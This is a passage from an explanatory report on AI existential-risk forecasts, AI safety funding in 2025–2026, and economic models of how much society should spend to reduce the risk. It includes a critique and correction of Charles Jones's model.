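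Other reviews found forecasters more accurate or optimists less so. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and AI scored 40.7%, but on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts of specific milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey "just right" overall. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions, and by September only one of the five it could settle had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

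These findings conflict less than they seem to. The ledger deliberately collects bold claims and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. Epoch AI's forecasters looked only about a year ahead, so a small error in the growth rate had less time to build up. Todd's cases are less independent than they look, because a general acceleration in AI would push most of the scores above their forecasts at once. They may also come from an unusually fast period. Still, anyone who relies on the 2047 date should take his results seriously, because researchers made that forecast in 2023, and their forecasts about mathematics have since proved decades too slow.

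Forecasters are also overconfident in both directions. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

There is a serious possibility that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, and also that it will take several decades. Current evidence favours earlier dates than researchers gave in 2023, but it isn't strong enough to be confident in any particular year.

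### Superforecasters and the danger

If superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, they may also have underestimated its danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts and debated them over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both figures are below the 5% in AI Impacts' survey, but that survey's question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

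The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a reason to trust their low figure less, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. The risk from superintelligence is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of arrival by 2100, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, puts the total risk at 0.3%. If events persuade her that arrival is 90% likely, her total rises to 0.9%. To reach 3%, she would also have to change her mind about how dangerous superintelligence is, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. An early arrival could also raise the chance of catastrophe, because people would have less time to learn how to control the system.

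*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several much higher estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is greater than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and conditions. They also may not be representative, since people with alarming views are more likely to make the news.

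Concern seems to have spread beyond such individuals. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only about 35% of respondents thought slower progress would be better for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the size of the change is uncertain.

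### How much weight the numbers can bear

People are bad at estimating small risks. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, also asked college graduates about extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

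Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the others', although they must have come across other small risks. Her reply makes it unlikely that respondents wrote 5% to mean "almost zero", but it does not show that the true risk is near 5%.

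Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about one in twenty of those days. A good record on other questions can't replace that check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. "How likely is a catastrophe if people build superintelligence?" is also a conditional question, about an event with no precedent.

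The estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously and that few regard it as certain. They cannot establish whether the risk is 1% or 10%, a difference that could greatly change a safety budget. Anyone who uses such a figure should check whether the decision changes when they try several values across at least that range.

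## How much is spent on AI safety now, and how much have people asked for?

Donors will probably give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times the roughly $566 million they gave in 2025. These totals are the sums for the 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects and one of the smaller funders, last updated the list on 1 November and warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

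More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funds. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grants reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

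Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, is higher than the foundation's own because it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Using the foundation's figure lowers the donors' total for 2025 to about $508 million.

The next largest entry, the OpenAI Foundation, is less certain. Manifund expects the foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. That programme covers protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If each area received an equal share of the $250 million, about $63 million would go to the safety of AI models. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

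Governments spend much less. The British science and technology department gave the UK AI Security Institute a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

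| Funder | Kind | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation | $351–409 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit part-owner of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million expected, partly for other causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million expected |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | Up to $100 million expected |
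| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | No annual figure | $100 million expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for two large donors | $35 million | $64 million expected |
| Seven smaller funders | Mostly pooled funds and charities | $32 million | $138 million expected |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | £66 million (about $88 million) | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| CAISI | Government | No figure | Up to $10 million |
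| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Over £15 million at launch | £27 million (about $36 million) in total |

The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025. By February 2026, governments, companies and charities had raised its total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Of more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, 60 succeeded, so the average grant was about £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and it trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Another grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems behaving as intended.

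### What the companies spend

The main spending missing from these figures is the AI companies' own safety research. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and wrote that it invests heavily in its own safety research, but it didn't say how much. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, but that much of its safety research will stay inside the company.

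The missing amount could be large. If the leading companies together employed 500 safety researchers at a cost of $1 million each, they would spend about as much as all the listed donors gave in 2025, before paying for any computing power. Even someone with full access to a company's accounts would have trouble working out the right number. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things its users don't want, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably count the cost as either safety or product development.

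Companies also give help in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions this promise but leaves it out of its main table.

### Why estimates differ

Some money may be counted twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself, and both appear in Manifund's table. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference to the total. They would matter more in a total that combined lists of donors with lists of recipients. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, all of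 which are already in Manifund's table.

Donors also tend to count a grant when they promise it, while the recipient may spend it over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. These grants add more than $138 million to a total of new commitments, but if the recipients spread the money evenly, they will spend only about $58 million of it in each of the first two years. The $1.85 billion figure therefore probably overstates how much safety work these donors are paying for in 2026, since part of it will pay for work in later years.

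People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as extinction. Other lists include cybersecurity or criminal misuse of AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI work, or about $30 million of the $35 million it lists. The American government's contribution also depends on the definition. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the $10 million for CAISI was part of $55 million that Congress gave CAISI's parent agency for AI research and measurement. Some of the other $45 million may also make AI safer.

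The definition matters even more for the early years. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the field would spend about $9 million in 2017. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. Counting even one year of that grant as safety spending would more than double Farquhar's total. McAleese reports that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

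If we take the 2017 and 2026 figures at face value, funding grew about two hundredfold in nine years, or roughly 80% a year. The real increase is uncertain because the recent lists include more kinds of work. But Coefficient Giving, a single donor whose figures use one set of categories, roughly doubled its commitments in 2025 and nearly tripled them in 2026.

### The comparison with industry spending

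Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about 400 times what the listed donors expect to give to AI safety.

This ratio compares different kinds of spending. The companies are buying buildings, chips and power equipment, much of which will run AI for paying customers or provide ordinary cloud services. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Safety research needs computing power too, but a large part of its cost is salaries. The donors' figure leaves out spending on the companies' own safety teams, which use some of the same chips.

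Even a fairer ratio would not prove that safety research is short of money. A country spends far more on building roads than on testing brakes, but to know whether it tests brakes enough, we would have to know how many crashes more testing would prevent. Similarly, the case for more safety funding depends on what researchers could do with the next million dollars. If control turns out to be easy, a few cheap methods might be enough.

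The comparison suggests that society could afford to spend much more on AI safety. Ten times the donors' 2026 total would be $18.5 billion, or 2.5% of the four companies' capital spending. Safety work will probably also have to grow, because much of that $740 billion will pay for more capable systems that somebody will have to check. The comparison doesn't show whether the field could use a sudden increase well.

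### Promises of future money

Future funding may depend heavily on the price of AI companies' shares. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut in November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion, about 60% of what all the listed donors expect to give in 2026. But the founders have not decided which causes to fund, and the shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells them. Many Anthropic employees, some of whom also plan to give, cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

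Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes. Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this forecast assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in AI share prices could then cut the budgets of people who investigate AI accidents, even if accidents had not become rarer. Donors might also hesitate to fund work that could hurt the companies that made them rich.

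Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund, it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the outcome of the AI policies it supports.

### How much people have asked for

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This target is more useful than the comparison with data centres because it compares research spending with research spending. But it is hard to check without knowing what each company spends on safety. "Ethical use" also covers much more than preventing loss of control, so a company could meet the target with work on privacy and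 bias and still do little to make sure that people could switch off a superintelligence.

OpenAI had made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligent AI. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew, falling to 2% if the total rose tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

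Smaller promises have also had mixed results. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund believes this never happened, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, started a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. It gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025, but has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be closing the fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second donor.

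Some American politicians have asked for more public money. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would allow CAISI $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double its current budget. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need, as Roll Call reports.

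The one-third target has a similar weakness. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues chose a share of research budgets that seemed proportionate to the danger, without calculating how much risk the money would remove. Economists have tried to calculate how much to spend based on the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake.

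## How much would it be worth spending to lower the risk?

When American regulators consider a new safety rule for cars or drinking water, they treat each death it would prevent as worth about $10 million. This figure is called the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by measuring how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

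In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The $100,000 is a single payment for all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones's 1% is well below the 5% median in the surveys of AI researchers.

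Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in response. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify losing 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues had calculated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, based on an early estimate that it would kill 0.44% of people.

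The pandemic shows that people will accept a large economic loss to avoid a small risk of death, but it is less useful as a guide to research budgets. Most of the 4% was output lost because people stayed at home, and they had good reason to think this would slow the virus. Nobody has equally good reason to think that paying AI researchers 4% of GDP would make superintelligence safe. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so to set a budget we also need to know how much of the risk the money would remove.

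### Choosing between consumption and safety

Jones's model describes a society that divides its income, *y*, between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. After a period of *T* years, either everybody dies or the danger is over. Society chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being people get from consumption during the period, and V is the well-being they can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive. The discount factor β makes later well-being count slightly less. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

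δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx).

The risk without any safety spending is δ0, and φ is the mitigable share, the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how quickly their spending works. The exponential term equals 1 when they spend nothing, which leaves the risk at δ0, and shrinks toward zero as spending grows without limit, which lowers the risk toward (1 − φ)δ0. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, so later dollars reduce the risk by less than earlier ones.

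The best level of spending satisfies the *first-order condition*

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

The left side is the well-being people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk when spent on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, society gains by moving another dollar from consumption to safety.

For his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years, half of which could be mitigated. He values the rest of an average American's life at $10 million, or 180 times a year's consumption. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the mitigable risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

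| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share of 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Mitigable share of 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
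| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can raise or lower the optimal budget. It can lower it because if spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk instead of 50%, society can remove most of that risk for less money and stop spending sooner.

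If the period of danger is shorter, society has fewer years to do the work, so it is worth spending more each year but not more in total. Spending 16.9% of GDP a year for five years comes to 0.85 of a year's GDP, while spending 10.2% a year for twenty years comes to about two years' GDP. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have a reason to want larger budgets now, even if they would spend less in total.

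Jones was unsure of most of these numbers, so he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the mitigable share ranged from 0 to 100%, and the fraction of mitigable risk removed by spending a year's GDP ranged from 0 to 99%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

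Jones chose the ranges behind these percentages and made every value within them equally likely, so the percentages are not probabilities that society ought to spend the money. Someone who thought safety research hardly ever worked would choose other ranges and get zero much more often.

### When the best answer is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's model this happens when

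αN · φ · δ0 · v < 1,

where v is the value of surviving, measured in years of consumption. At baseline, αN is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, or 6.93. The value of life starts at 180 years of consumption. Jones reduces it to 135, because a forty-year-old with forty years left will have only thirty left when the danger comes, and discounting brings it down to about 122.

With a 1% risk, the left side is 6.93 × φ × 0.01 × 122, or about 8.5φ, which is less than 1 if φ is below about 0.12. So if unlimited money could remove less than about 12% of the risk, optimal spending in the model is zero. Jones's quicker approximation gives a limit of about 17%. Optimal spending is also zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if safety work is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

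The mitigable share depends partly on whether people can control a superintelligence, but it also includes any risk they could avoid by not building one. So even someone who thought control was impossible might put φ well above 0.12.

### Ten years of costs

Jones's baseline numbers are inconsistent. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If each life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The first dollar spent yields more than the average dollar, but it still returns only about 40 cents, so on these assumptions society should spend nothing.

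Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, and Jones calculates that removing *all* of the mitigable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The model seems to include ten years of safety spending in its estimate of how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption in its estimate of the cost.

Counting all ten years of costs has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones's result of 15.8% therefore fits a risk of 10%, not 1%. If we keep his other baseline assumptions, the corrected results are roughly these:

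| Risk without safety spending | Best yearly spending for ten years, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 23% |

Spending now becomes worthwhile when the mitigable part of the risk exceeds about 1.2 percentage points. If half of the risk is mitigable, the total risk must exceed about 2.4%. With a 1% risk, no value of φ is high enough to justify spending, so the limit of 0.12 no longer applies. Among Jones's variations, only the one that counts a future generation would still clearly justify spending, at about 5% of GDP a year.

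The results of the random runs change too. By a rough calculation, the best amount to spend would be zero in more than three quarters of the runs with risks of up to 2%, and in about half of those with risks of up to 10%. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified therefore holds only if the risk is larger, or safety work more effective, than he assumed.

His result about timing still holds in the corrected model, and the effect is stronger. With a 10% risk, the recommended spending is about 28% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, 16% if ten years and 6% if twenty.

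Even after the correction, the sums are large for people who accept the higher estimates of the risk. At the surveys' median of 5%, the model's recommended spending is still about 8% of GDP, or some $2.5 trillion a year. But much of the argument's appeal was that it hardly depended on the size of the risk, and that is no longer true. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said that large economic sacrifices make sense "even if the probability is 1%". That is true only if those sacrifices lower the risk much more cheaply than in his baseline.

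### An effectiveness nobody has measured

Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the mitigable risk, then tried other values. He did not estimate the effectiveness of this spending from data. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Li Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

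Gan's model shows how much can depend on this number. He considers a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit without delaying AI development by more than a year. In his main scenario, which he bases on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without extra safety knowledge, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

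Existing experiments don't measure how much a safety method lowers the risk of extinction. Chen and colleagues could measure how far their methods reduced flattery in small models, but nobody knows how to estimate from that result how much the probability of extinction would fall.

The first few billion dollars might also achieve far more than Jones's risk function implies. In that function, the first dollar is only moderately better than the millionth or the billionth. In practice, researchers may try the cheapest and most promising ideas first. Jones makes a separate rough estimate on the assumption that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is then

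0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

If we spread the benefit over ten years of costs, as before, this becomes 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. That is much less than Jones's headline figures but about thirty times what the listed donors expect to give in 2026. On this assumption it is always best to spend something, because the first dollars lower the risk so much. The two assumptions give opposite answers for a 1% risk, and the evidence isn't good enough to choose between them.

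Other economists have calculated only how much removing the risk would be worth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a 1% chance that AI causes extinction immediately, followed by a 1% chance that it does so fifty years later because people cannot correct it. They find that society should be willing to give up between 12% and 98% of its consumption, every year for ever, to avoid these risks. The figure depends on how patient people are and how fast AI makes the economy grow.

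These numbers are so high partly because Growiec and Prettner assume that safe AI would make the economy grow by 5–40% a year indefinitely, so extinction would destroy an enormously rich future. They also assume that the payment removes the risk completely. Their result is therefore the most it would be worth paying for a guarantee of safety, and no such guarantee is available.

### Without counting future generations

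Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore the trillions of potential future people often cited in arguments about extinction. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates imply a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade. For the average American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

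Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill at least five ninths of Americans, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
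2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if future generations are not counted. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost with a more typical value of life, a lower discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

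These calculations are cautious except at the most important step, which is estimating how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The figure is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. They assume that each dollar removes roughly twenty times as much risk as in Jones's baseline, which is why their measures pass easily and his would not.

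Shulman and Thornley's figures are also of little use for judging a very large budget for AI safety. The two allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest of their budget goes to preventing pandemics. The listed donors expect to give almost a fifth of that $10 billion in 2026 alone. Shulman and Thornley wrote that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which left many cheap opportunities. Donors may have since funded some of them.

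Counting future generations would raise the amount worth spending. In Jones's model, counting one future generation the size of the present population more than triples the value of survival and nearly doubles the best budget, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If governments gave full weight to every person who might ever live, even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy, because it could mean higher taxes and deep cuts to pensions and medical care.

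Shulman and Thornley also think it would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures would already have funding and measures often overlap. Suppose the risk is 1% and each of two programmes would halve it. The first removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second then removes only 0.25. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges, which could help a few survivors rebuild civilisation but would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for these on what people are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

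Shulman and Thornley's argument about overlap works best when there is a limited list of good measures. It is weaker for AI if researchers do not yet know which methods will work, because a larger budget could let them try more ideas. Still, they are right that the basic case does not need a special theory about future people. A disagreement over whether AI safety deserves $1 billion or $100 billion a year is mainly about how large the risk is and how much research can reduce it.

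### What asteroid defence suggests

The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones does. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on his paper, she looks at what the United States has spent on defence against asteroids. Like a superintelligence, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflected one would protect all the others too. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

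Chevalier puts the chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at about 2.4 in a million a year, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which in a population of 340 million saves about 4,000 lives on average. She generously estimates the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million for each life, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for a life ten years from now. If we put Chevalier's value into Jones's original model, with its costs counted only once, his baseline answer for how much to spend falls to zero.

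This is good evidence of how governments behave, but not of what safety is worth. Most people would not conclude that their lives were worth only a tenth as much because Congress was slow to fund asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may find very small risks hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. The risk from AI would be even harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of it the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

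She also questions whether extinction would be exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Some people may think it would be less bad, while others think it would be far worse, because it would also end everything people have built. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. That share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences.

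### Leaving the bill to others

Jones's model has a single decision-maker, but in reality many countries would have to decide. Suppose a safety project costs $1 billion and ten countries would each gain $300 million from it. Together they would gain three times the cost, but no country would gain enough to fund the project alone, and each would like the others to pay, which economists call free-riding. Chevalier found that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

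She expects AI to be harder because developing it is so profitable. If the United States paid for alignment research, other countries could use the results for free. If it restricted its own companies, other countries might speed up their AI development and undo some of the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes how countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages. Some might sign an agreement and secretly continue developing dangerous AI.

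Free-riding weakens the case for safety research less than the case for slowing AI development. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, compares American costs with American lives, so any project that passes this test would be worth funding even if no other country contributed. When foreign companies copy a safety method without paying for it, Americans become safer too. By contrast, a government that slows its own companies may get little protection if foreign companies take the lead.

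If countries shared the costs, more projects would be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley imagine a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, prepared by scientists from several countries, identifies areas of research where even competitors would gain from working together, including risk evaluations and ways to verify agreements. Each competitor would still prefer that others pay for this research.

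AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each company keeps racing because it thinks its rivals would continue even if it slowed down, and that it may be safer than they are. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would spread the cost among the companies, and it would probably also slow AI development by making it more expensive.

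### Safety, speed and learning

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of development. He points out that most of the measures Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, if a company had to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, the delay could cost far more than the tests. A safety budget would then leave out most of the cost, and perhaps most of the benefit.

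In an earlier paper, Jones modeled a society deciding whether to accept faster growth along with a one-time chance of extinction. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, people whose well-being rose steadily with each doubling of income would accept a 33% risk. People who gained less from extra wealth would accept at most 2%, or about 25% if AI also cured diseases and halved death rates. Slowing AI down could therefore do great harm if it delayed medical advances, and Jones's later model leaves that harm out.

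Gan tries to study both choices together in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the paper's scenario, a company uses half of its computing power to develop more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. It can take more computing power for safety from customers, which leaves the pace of development unchanged, or from capability research, which slows development. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Over the 18 months the scenario covers, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received.

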